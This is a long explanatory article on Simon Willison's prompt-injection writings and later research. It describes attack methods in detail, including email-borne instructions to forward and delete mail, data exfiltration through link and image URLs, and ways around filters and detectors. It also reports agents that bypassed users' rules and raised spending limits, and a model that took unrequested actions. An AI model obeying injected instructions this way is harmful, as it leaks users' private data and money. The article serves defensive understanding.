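# Simon Willison's "Prompt injection: What's the worst that can happen?" and his other 2023 explainers

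## What prompt injection is, and what Willison published about it in 2023

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text and can follow written instructions. The developer writes instructions for the model and combines them with text from elsewhere, such as a user's message, a web page or an email. An attacker who controls some of that text can insert conflicting instructions, and the model may follow those instead. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022 and explained it to other developers throughout 2023 in blog posts, interviews and a webinar. The piece that drew the most attention, *Prompt injection: What's the worst that can happen?*, appeared on 14 April 2023, when developers had begun to connect models to email accounts, databases and search engines.

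### The translation app

Willison's standard example is an app that translates text into French. The developer writes a fixed instruction telling the model to translate whatever follows and to return the translation and the detected language in a structured format called JSON. The app then adds the user's text to the end. Willison reduced the whole program to one expression, `gpt3(instruction_prompt + user_input)`, in which the plus sign joins the two strings of text.

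Acting as an attacker, he then entered a request to use the language of a stereotypical 18th-century pirate instead of French, followed by a sentence about a security hole. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the app, gave a reply that began "Yer system be havin' a hole in the security". It followed the developer's instruction to format the output as JSON, but not the instruction to translate into French.

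Prompt injection is possible because the model receives the instruction and the user's text as one list of numbers. Software cuts the joined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. If the instruction becomes the numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ and the user's text becomes *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the model receives the single list *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, and its task is to produce tokens that plausibly continue it. The list does not record that one person wrote the first *m* numbers and a stranger wrote the rest. A developer can add quotation marks or other delimiters around the stranger's text, but Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, pointed out that the delimiters become numbers in the same list.

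Newer interfaces that separate the developer's instructions from the user's input still don't reliably prevent prompt injection. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepts a "system prompt" from the developer and a separate message from the user. Willison used the system prompt to tell GPT-4 to translate into French, then entered a user message that imitated a new system prompt asking for pirate English, and GPT-4 replied in pirate English. In a November 2023 note, collected in his archive *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, he observed that OpenAI's interface takes the parts of a prompt in separate fields but then joins them into "a single token stream". The markers between the parts have some effect because companies train their models to give the system prompt more weight, but they don't guarantee that a model will follow it. Research that Willison has since discussed suggests one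 reason is that models distinguish speakers partly by the style of a text, which an attacker can copy.

The name comes from SQL injection, an older flaw that also arises when a program mixes instructions with untrusted text. In SQL injection, a careless program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, so a visitor who types a command to delete a table gets the table deleted. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the username to the database separately, so that the database never reads the username as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped that model makers would offer something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots and that attacks through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that the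 idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

### Jailbreaks, leaked prompts and whose problem it is

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean a different attack, jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing content that its makers trained it to refuse. In Willison's favourite example, which he retold in a December 2023 interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, a user told ChatGPT that their late grandmother used to whisper the secrets of a napalm factory at bedtime and asked it to play her part, and it gave them the recipe. That user wanted the forbidden answer, whereas in prompt injection someone else's text turns the software against a user who may have done nothing unusual.

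In a March 2024 post, since collected in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison wrote that an attack counts as prompt injection, rather than jailbreaking, only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. He also thought the stakes were very different, arguing that a jailbreak mostly produces an embarrassing screenshot and that anyone determined to make napalm has other sources. That argument weakens as models become more capable and hold more dangerous knowledge. The distinction holds regardless, because a model that refused every dangerous request could still forward a company's sales figures to a stranger.

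Prompt injection can be used to extract an application's hidden prompt, which usually does little harm. In 2022 Willison got GPT-3, running a translation prompt, to output "LOL" followed by a copy of its full instructions. In May 2023 a user, Marvin von Hagen, got GitHub's programming assistant Copilot Chat to reveal its rules, including one against revealing them. Willison advised developers to regard such leaks as inevitable, treat their prompts as public and stop spending time on hiding them.

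In *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, a talk to developers in May 2023, Willison (2023) called it "crucially important" that the attack targets the applications people build on models and not the models themselves. The developer's own code creates the opening when it joins the developer's instructions to untrusted text, so an application is vulnerable by default, whoever supplies the model. The harm depends on what the developer has connected. A hijacked translation app may do little damage, but a hijacked assistant with access to a mailbox can expose private email. The model company's safety training offers little protection, since a request to search for sales figures and forward them is wrong only because of who sent it, and contains nothing that a model should refuse on sight.

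The slogan "an attack on applications" is accurate about who gets hurt and who has to act, but less accurate about the cause. Although developers cause the exposure, they cannot fix the underlying weakness, which is that the model cannot reliably identify the source of its instructions. Willison conceded this to RedMonk when he said that he could not tell the owner of a vulnerable application what to change, and that anyone who found a fix would have produced a major result in AI research.

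Willison found an example of this confusion in Purple Llama, a set of safety tools and advice that Meta released in December 2023 for people who build on language models. It consisted of a 27-page *Responsible Use Guide*, a model called Llama Guard that detects toxic content, and a set of cybersecurity benchmarks. Willison noted on 8 December that the guide mentioned prompt injection only once and defined it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", which describes jailbreaking. A developer who relied on that definition would use a content filter such as Llama Guard and think the problem was solved, but an instruction to forward someone's email isn't toxic, so a filter for toxic content could miss it. Willison suspected that Meta said so little because, like everyone else, it didn't know how to fix prompt injection.

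Not everyone follows Willison's usage. According to *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, by the security company Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues of threats, the OWASP list of risks for LLM applications and MITRE's ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection because both manipulate a model through crafted input. That is reasonable, and the two attacks do overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in a system prompt, so a user who talks the product out of those rules has performed both at once. But the broad usage can mislead the developers Willison was writing for. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he wrote that developers who hear "prompt injection" and think of tricking a model into giving out napalm recipes "will frequently ignore this issue as irrelevant to them". Specialists have mixed up the terms too. Learn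 Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how its writer changed position only after a public exchange that included Willison.

### How a model uses a tool

A language model can only produce text. It cannot send an email or search a database, so developers surround it with ordinary software that acts on what it writes. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, described the usual arrangement, which he had built himself in a few dozen lines of code:

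1. The developer's prompt tells the model that whenever it needs to search the user's email it should write a line in a set form, such as `action:search_email(search terms go here)`.
2. Ordinary software scans everything the model writes for lines of that form.
3. When it finds one, it pulls out the search terms and runs the search.
4. It adds the results to the next prompt, and the model carries on from there, perhaps by requesting another tool.

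An outsider can attack at the fourth step. Anyone can send an email, and the text of the emails in the search results is now in the same list of tokens as the developer's instructions. The attacker doesn't need to write the command itself, which software could easily strip out. A plain English request to find and delete certain messages is enough if it leads the model to write the command. Kai Greshake and his collaborators coined the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks hidden in material that the model reads while it works.

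In the spring of 2023 this arrangement moved quickly from experiments into products. ChatGPT plugins let OpenAI's chatbot call outside services, and users could switch on several at once. Auto-GPT, a free program, let a model pursue a goal through a chain of tool requests with little supervision. Willison had himself written a plugin that let ChatGPT query databases. He worried most about the growing number of combinations, because one plugin could bring in a stranger's text while another held private data. He wrote in April that with tools like these, prompt injection "turns from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". On 15 May he recorded the first attack he had seen in the wild on a ChatGPT plugin, in which someone had added instructions to the end of a YouTube video's transcript.

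In June 2023, OpenAI added the same loop to its programming interface as "function calling". In its announcement, it advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The loop has changed little since. Willison's page *75 posts tagged "llm-tool-use"* still defines tool use as a model requesting an outside tool and getting the result back. Most people now call an assistant that works this way an agent.

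### Willison and the origin of the name

Willison is a web developer who helped create Django, a widely used framework for building websites, while working at a small newspaper in Kansas. He later ran a startup that the ticketing company Eventbrite bought, and now develops Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing data. Web security had been part of his work for years, which helps explain why a string of pasted text reminded him of SQL injection.

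Willison did not discover prompt injection, as he has said repeatedly. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence into French but followed the instructions in the sentence instead, replying "Haha pwned!!" The next day, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on his blog. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the AI security company had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made its report public only after the attack was in the news. Willison contributed the name, the comparison with SQL injection, and a long effort to make developers take notice.

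### The 2023 pieces and their reception

Seven pieces from 2023 carry most of that effort:

- 14 April: *What's the worst that can happen?* answers people who had asked Willison whether the problem was really so bad. It describes what attackers could do to assistants with tools, including the theft of email and other private data.
- 25 April: *The Dual LLM pattern* is for people building such assistants. It proposes a design in which the model that holds the tools never sees untrusted content.
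- 2 May: *Prompt injection explained* is the transcript of a twelve-minute talk that opened a webinar run by LangChain, which makes a popular library for building LLM applications. Willison introduced the attack and argued that the usual defences fail. The other panellists included researchers from Nvidia.
- 11 May: *Delimiters won't save you* corrects a lesson in an online course for developers, made in partnership with OpenAI, that recommended delimiters as a protection.
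- 14 October: a post on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, extends the warning to images. Willison's index to the series calls the feature a whole new set of openings for attack.
- 27 November: *Prompt injection explained, November 2023 edition* is an edited extract from the podcast *Newsroom Robots*, for listeners with no background in security. Willison thought it one of the clearest overviews he had given.
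- 20 December: *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection* (2023) takes one answer from the RedMonk interview, on what builders can do while no fix exists, and puts it in front of developers.

Willison's tag archive has one entry for August 2023, in which he recommends a talk by Greshake's team at the security conference Black Hat. The archive lists no conference talk by Willison that month, but this is only weak evidence that he didn't give one.

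The April post reached well beyond Willison's usual readers. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted its passages on email and search engines as *The game theory of prompt injections* and called these "some of the problems to actually worry about". The developer Matt Rickard recommended the post five days after it appeared. In *Sandbox Your Prompts*, Rickard (2023) thought prompt injection should keep language models out of large companies for now. Willison (2023) noted on 26 April that Thomas Claburn had interviewed him at length for the technology site The Register.

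The trade publication VentureBeat devoted an article to the post but got an important detail backwards. It reported that Willison had demonstrated a prompt injection "guaranteed to work 100% of the time". Willison had used those words about defences, to say that he had not yet seen one with such a guarantee. VentureBeat also described attackers connecting models to agents such as Auto-GPT, but Willison's point was that users and developers make that connection and an attacker only has to send text. The security specialists VentureBeat interviewed disagreed about how serious the risk was. Dan Shiebler of Abnormal Security thought it was probably serious enough to keep many companies from adopting autonomous agents. Joseph Thacker of AppOmni expected vulnerabilities, but nothing like "the end of the world".

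## What an injected instruction can do to an assistant's user

Willison's pirate attack did no harm because the translation app could only return text to the person who typed the attack. Willison argued in the April 2023 post that the harm depends on what the model can read and do. In December, he told RedMonk more specifically that problems arise when a model exposed to untrusted text also has access to private data or can act on the world.

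Security engineers call the most dangerous case a *confused deputy*, a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. A stranger who sends an email isn't authorised to read the recipient's mailbox, but the recipient's assistant is. If the stranger's email leads the assistant to forward messages, the mail service receives a request from an authorised program and carries it out. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the mail service. In the Dual LLM post, Willison used the term for assistants that send or delete email on an outsider's instructions.

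Specialists now accept this argument. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported on a June 2026 talk in which Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security said that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions. Willison's 2023 examples, some of them working demonstrations and others predictions, include both kinds of harm.

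### Hijacked actions

In March 2023 the developer Justin Alvey posted a video of an email assistant he had built for his phone. A speech-recognition model transcribed his voice, and ChatGPT's API turned his words into commands for searching and answering his email. In the video, the assistant told him that someone called Amy had asked whether he was ready to submit a piece of work, then sent her the reply he dictated. Alvey also published part of the prompt, which used sample dialogue to show the model how to format commands.

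Willison asked what would happen if an incoming email imitated that dialogue. His example told the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an outsider, delete them, and then delete the email containing the instruction. The assistant would read the instruction while summarising the user's mail, and could carry it out because it was able to send and delete messages. The user might notice nothing, since the last step removes the evidence. Willison thought nothing in the default design would prevent this, but he did not report trying it on Alvey's assistant, so the attack was hypothetical.

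Willison wanted to build himself a personal assistant called Marvin. In his Dual LLM post, an incoming email contains an instruction to delete all the mail of Marvin's owner. In the version he gave to RedMonk, the instruction is to find password-reset links, forward them and delete the originals. That would do far more damage than losing a few messages, because anyone who holds a reset link can choose a new password and take over the account. Willison said he could not safely build Marvin without proof that it would follow his instructions and nobody else's.

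Other people built such an assistant anyway. OpenClaw is open source, and users run it on their own machines and connect it to their email, chats and files. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison (2026) said that hundreds of thousands of people had set it up, despite the security risks and a difficult installation.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested the assistant OpenClaw under realistic conditions in May 2026. They installed it on a server with working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and gave it a real cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. They then planted instructions in material it would read during ordinary tasks. The instructions had five goals: to send wallet information to an outsider, forward a summary of the inbox, transfer cryptocurrency, switch off the firewall, and download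 and run the attacker's program. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the planted text influenced the assistant and the attacker's goal was achieved. Another language model judged the results, and for goals that left traces, such as sent mail or transaction records, the researchers checked those too.

They ran 169 cases with each of five models. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

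| Where the instruction was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

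The email row is the closest test of the attacks Willison imagined on Alvey's assistant and on Marvin. The attack can work, but it usually fails on these models. The totals are less informative because they depend on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. For example, 15 of the 18 successes behind Claude Opus 4.6's 10.7% came through group chat.

The group-chat result arose because OpenClaw passed messages from everyone in a group to the model under the label "user", which marks someone entitled to give instructions, whereas it labelled emails as tool output. Part of the fault therefore lay in OpenClaw's code, which fits Willison's description of prompt injection as an attack on applications. The repository figures rest on only four cases, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that repeated runs would make the uncertainty in all the rates clearer.

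A public contest produced a more reassuring result. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and extract a secret from it. About 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the lowest email rate in LivePI, and its prompt prohibited revealing credentials or running commands because of anything in an email. Marvin would need more freedom, because Willison's first example of a useful request was to update his to-do list from a colleague's email, which requires the assistant to act on what a message says.

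Better models may resist more attacks but still do more damage when one succeeds. In June 2026, Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar and walked away from his computer. The model opened browser windows, devised a way to take screenshots of them and wrote a small web server to collect measurements, none of which he had requested. He thought such a model would probably be more suspicious of malicious instructions, but he found the harm it could do if it followed them "terrifying". The April argument about access should therefore also consider ability, because two assistants with identical permissions can pose very different risks if one is much better at using them.

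### Stolen data

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of private data to an attacker. Willison illustrated it with a plugin he had written to let ChatGPT query a database through Datasette, imagining a user who had also installed an email plugin. An attacker could email this user instructions for ChatGPT to look up ten customers' email addresses, put them in the URL of a page on the attacker's website, and display that URL as a link labelled as a list of valuable customers. The user would see only a plausible link in a reply about their email, but clicking it would send the full URL, including the customers' email addresses, to the attacker's website.

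Willison demonstrated only part of this attack. The caption to his screenshot shows that he typed the instruction into ChatGPT himself. ChatGPT ran the query and produced a link containing users' details, which proved that it would prepare private data for exfiltration when told to. The demonstration did not prove that ChatGPT would follow the same instruction in an email, or that a user would click the link.

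An attacker can also steal data through an image, which, unlike a link, doesn't require the user to click. Many chat products let the model include images in a reply by writing their web addresses, and the user's browser requests each image automatically. If the model has written private data into an address on the attacker's server, the browser sends the data there as soon as the reply appears. The model can first encode the data so that it looks like a meaningless string. An assistant that can contact websites directly can send the data without a link or an image, and its user would see nothing.

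Roman Samoilenko demonstrated the image method in ChatGPT in April 2023. His website added hidden instructions to any text a visitor copied, so a visitor who pasted the text into ChatGPT also pasted the instructions. The image was a single pixel, too small to notice. According to a later note by Willison, OpenAI only began to mitigate the problem in December 2023.

By then a researcher had also demonstrated the delivery step missing from Willison's own test. Willison told RedMonk that the researcher hid instructions in a Google document and shared it with a user of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard then put the user's earlier conversation into an image address. Google allowed images only from its own domains, but customers could host small programs on one of them, and the researcher used such a program to collect the data. Google fixed the flaw after the researcher reported it.

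EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, used the same attack through corporate email. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's messages and files. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material and wrote some of that material into an image address. The browser loaded the image without a click. Microsoft also restricted where images could come from, but Aim's researchers got around this by sending the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers.

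EchoLeak confirmed that an outsider's email could make a widely used product release private data, a part of Willison's Datasette scenario that he had left untested. But like the Bard attack, it was the work of researchers who reported what they found, so it is evidence that the product had a weakness, not that anyone used it to steal data.

### Distorted answers

An attacker can also exploit a user's trust in an assistant's answers, without touching the user's accounts or data. The academic Mark Riedl added a line to his web page in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. When Bing's search assistant answered questions about him, it read the page and repeated the claim. Anyone who knew Riedl would have noticed the joke, but a user would have had little reason to question a more believable lie.

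This example qualifies the claim that harm depends on access. Bing could cause harm without private data or the power to act, because a reader might rely on what it said. Willison expected businesses to exploit this, and imagined product pages with hidden text telling models to favour their product in any comparison. He later gave the example of someone asking for the best tent for four people. He also saw a wider problem of gullibility that even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not solve, since false claims about a tent could mislead the model without giving it any instruction.

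Riedl's note was a real injection, but the product pages were a forecast. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague measured how common such text is. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, they were left with 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Most of the injections were invisible to human visitors. In the October 2025 collection, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

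Of these injections, 1,521 were written to influence what a model would say about a person, product or source. More than 1,000 promoted content or products, 502 demanded positive reviews, and 48 promoted job candidates. Willison's prediction has come true, though on a small scale. Most of the other injections came from a conflict between website owners and the programs that collect their text, which he had not described in these examples. Thousands told such programs to output rubbish, to leave personal or copyrighted material alone, or to reveal that they were AI.

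Only 13 injections were attempts to extract information, and nine of those targeted the system prompt. This doesn't show that data theft is rare, because the study couldn't cover private email, where Willison expected such attacks to arrive. It would also miss websites that show their instructions only to AI agents, and injections that avoid the usual phrases.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each in four formats. When the page was plain text, the models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time, and the smallest models did so 8% of the time. The rate fell to 1.1% when the page kept its HTML code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. These models had no tools, so the test measured distorted summaries but not hijacked actions. Even a low rate may justify adding a line of hidden text for a business that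 wants a better write-up, since adding it is free.

### Manipulation of the user

A hijacked assistant can also talk its user into giving something away. Greshake's team demonstrated this on Bing Chat, a chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser that answered questions about the page on screen. The team hid instructions in invisible text on a web page. When Bing Chat read the page, it took on a pirate accent and tried to learn the user's real name without arousing suspicion. It then offered a link containing the name spelled backwards. Clicking the link would send the name to the attacker.

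This demonstration was more complete than Willison's Datasette test because the instructions came from a web page rather than from the user. Apart from the accent, the user would have noticed only a chatbot making conversation. The attack did not need access to stored data because the user supplied the name. In *Compromising LLMs*, Willison called the team's paper the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen.

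Willison also imagined ways to steal a user's data without a link. In the Dual LLM post, the assistant gives the user a block of encoded text containing their private data and promises a funny picture of a monkey if they paste it into a certain website. In another version, a false error message tells the user to paste a code into a website to recover lost work. He did not test either trick, but he pointed out that language models are good at persuasive writing.

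Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, described a proof-of-concept attack on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and presented a personalised phishing message. The message would have appeared inside the bank's own app, where people have good reason to trust what they read. The researchers' company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising such flaws.

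Khodayari and colleagues found a cruder form of manipulation on the open web, where one website contained 1,262 injected instructions for models to send their users to a different site.

### The major attack that Willison kept predicting

In December 2023, Willison told RedMonk that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost money through prompt injection. He thought it inevitable that someone would, and doubted that people would take the problem seriously before a headline-grabbing attack. These predictions are separate, because a small theft would fulfil the first without making headlines.

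In a summer 2025 interview that he shared in *Screaming in the Cloud* (2025), Willison predicted a major breach within six months. That December, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), he wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a prominent case of real economic harm. In January, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026), he admitted that he made this prediction of a major breach every six months and that "every six months it doesn't happen".

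He then made it again, forecasting a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. The phrase refers to the space shuttle lost in 1986 and comes from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argued that organisations grow used to unsafe practices because nothing has gone wrong yet, as NASA did before the accident. Willison's worst case was a worm, an injection that takes over a programmer's agent and copies itself into software that other programmers install. In June 2026 he still described the disaster as yet to come. Miessler (2026) did the same in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, suggesting in August that the "first big AI hack" might spread through assistants that read email.

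A quiet period is poor evidence of safety, for the reasons Rehberger gives. But his argument is not evidence that a disaster is close, and anyone whose forecast has failed can use it to make the same forecast again. Willison's record supports his account of what attackers could do much better than his expectations about when they would do it.

Criminal interest became easier to see in 2026. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale supplied evidence that payments are a realistic target. Nine of the ten leading models they tested bypassed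 their users' rules and raised spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

Hidden text on a website can prove that someone attempted a theft, and a laboratory test can prove that such a theft could work, but neither proves that a victim lost money. The lack of a famous case doesn't prove that nobody has. A company may settle a small loss privately, and an attack that deletes its own traces, like the one Willison imagined against Alvey's assistant, could leave the victim with nothing to report.

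## Why Willison thinks filters are not enough

In the LangChain webinar of 2 May 2023, Willison rejected the obvious defence against an email like the one to Marvin, a filter that recognises and blocks malicious text. He was speaking to people who were building such filters, in a session hosted by LangChain's co-founder, Harrison Chase.

One panellist, Willem Pienaar, created Rebuff, which Continual's *LLM Applications* lists as software for detecting prompt injection. Two weeks earlier, he had presented a public prompt injection challenge in MLOps Community's *Prompt Injection Game* (2023). Kojin Oshiba came from Robust Intelligence, which sold software for testing and protecting AI models. Jonathan Cohen and Christopher Parisien worked at Nvidia Research. Nvidia had just released NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit for setting rules on what a chatbot may do and checking its input and output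 against them. Nvidia had also found security flaws in some optional LangChain components, including one that let an attacker run code. LangChain's developers learned of the last of these flaws only on 20 April.

With products like these, a developer could keep building assistants with broad access and add a layer to catch attacks. The two questions at the end of Willison's published transcript don't directly defend that idea. Chase asked how strict developers should be about a simple chatbot. Oshiba asked whether security standards and company security teams could help, as they do elsewhere. Willison replied that security engineers can write guides to defeating SQL injection because they know how to defeat it, but nobody yet knew what a guide to prompt injection should recommend.

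### The 99% argument

Willison's case against filters has four steps:

1. Language models are unpredictable, so nobody can guarantee that a filter built on one will catch every attack.
2. Attackers are intelligent and motivated, and they keep trying until something gets through.
3. A single success can be enough to expose a user's private data.
4. A filter that stops 99% of attacks therefore leaves the application insecure.

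Willison told the audience that 99% protection is "a failing grade" in application security. He added that if developers had settled for 99% protection against SQL injection, none of the data in their systems would be safe.

A simple calculation supports Willison's view if attackers can retry easily. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of getting past the filter and the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. With a filter ten times better, which misses one attack in a thousand, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for a 63% chance, and a program can easily send that many emails.

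A public contest run by Microsoft produced almost exactly the situation Willison described. Contestants emailed a defended assistant and tried to make it send a message of their choosing. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed about 461,600 submissions and found that the system withstood more than 99% of them, but 0.72%, or about 3,300, succeeded completely.

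The formula underestimates the risk because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first, and once they find an attack that works, they can reuse or share it.

Other kinds of dependence between attempts make the calculation too pessimistic. An email that failed once will probably fail again, and some targets may resist everything an attacker tries. If half of all targets are immune and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts on each target will beat only about half of them, not 95%. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 followed this pattern. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after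 200 attempts, and 57.1% with safeguards.

Fernando Irarrázaval's assistant withstood about 6,000 emails in a contest, which suggests that the success rate of attacks can also be far below 1%. If the attempts had been independent, a rate above 0.05% would probably have produced at least one breach. Many of the emails were presumably similar, so that limit is less certain.

Willison's first step is the weakest as he worded it. He said that security based on probability is "no security at all", but encryption is based on probability too, since an attacker could guess the key. People rely on encryption because they can calculate how unlikely a correct guess is, and because a wrong guess gives the attacker almost no help with the next one. Nobody can calculate how likely an attack on a language model is to succeed. Randomness also isn't the main problem, because some inputs could still fool a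 model that always gave the same answer to the same text, and nobody can test every possible text.

### Pleading, delimiters and detectors

Willison called the simplest defence "prompt begging" and considered it a complete waste of time. The developer of the translation app adds a sentence asking the model to ignore any attempt to change its task, and the attacker then claims to have changed their mind and asks for a pirate poem.

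Later evidence is more favourable to asking the model to be careful. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that stronger instructions in the prompt were the most effective single defence of those it compared, although they affected some models' ordinary work more than others'. Such instructions can therefore be worth a developer's time, but they don't give the guarantee that Willison wanted.

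The OpenAI course that recommended delimiters, *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, included an example prompt asking the model to summarise a passage enclosed in triple backticks. The passage contained an instruction to forget the task and write a poem about cuddly panda bears. When Willison tried the example on 11 May, the model summarised the instruction instead of obeying it.

He then defeated the defence in two ways. First, he put backticks in his own text, which a developer could prevent by removing them or by choosing random delimiters. His second attack used no delimiters. It made the summary look finished and then asked for a panda poem, which the model wrote. Willison was especially disappointed that the defence failed because, as far as he knew, it was the first solution to prompt injection that OpenAI had published.

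The most serious proposal was to use AI to detect attacks, which Willison called "the default thing everyone leaps to". A developer can have a model check incoming text for attacks, or check the assistant's output for signs that an attack has succeeded. Willison accepted that a filter for known attacks is easy to build, but attacks that nobody has seen yet are harder to catch.

Hashmi and colleagues measured this difficulty by training a detector to predict which contest emails would make the assistant use a tool. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 0.527 on emails drawn at random from the same pool as its training data. When they trained it on the contest's first phase and tested it on the second, the score fell to 0.077. High scores in other studies may partly reflect flawed test data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not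 Just the Injection* (2026) found that in standard datasets a detector can rely on the position, length or formatting of a passage instead of recognising the attack.

Filters also raise false alarms, a problem Willison's talk did not cover. One of Hashmi and colleagues' detectors wrongly flagged 65.2% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words, though training on similar harmless examples reduced this to 0.6%. Even a low rate matters when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one in 124,000 pages on the open web. At that rate, a detector that caught 99% of injections and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every real attack, and users would soon learn to dismiss its warnings.

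### Tests with stronger attacks

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which the attacker keeps revising against a particular defence until one succeeds. The 14 authors, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

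Their results cover all three defences that Willison rejected. Two methods that mark or repeat the trusted instructions in the prompt failed more than 95% of the time. Three of the four detectors failed in over 90% of cases, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed in 71%. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest, and between them they succeeded in every scenario.

These attackers had large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt, advantages that a criminal might lack. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure how much effort that would take. They still recommended detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. In his November 2025 review of the paper, *New prompt injection papers*,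 Willison (2025) was gloomier than Nasr and colleagues and did not expect reliable defences any time soon.

Three studies from 2026 found similar gaps while giving the attacker less help or changing the attack's goal. *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, by Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, tested instructions that take effect later in a conversation, with 30 trials on each of nine commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. *On Task, Off Track*, by Gong, Wang and colleagues, tested attacks that leave most of a correct answer intact but add an error, such as the wrong starting time for a workshop. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, tested emails that gave an assistant false reasons to think an action was appropriate.

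| Study | System | Success of ordinary attacks | Success of the stronger or subtler attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Nine commercial agents | At most 3% | 43–83% |
| Gong and colleagues | Meta SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | An email assistant | Under 1% | 96.7% |

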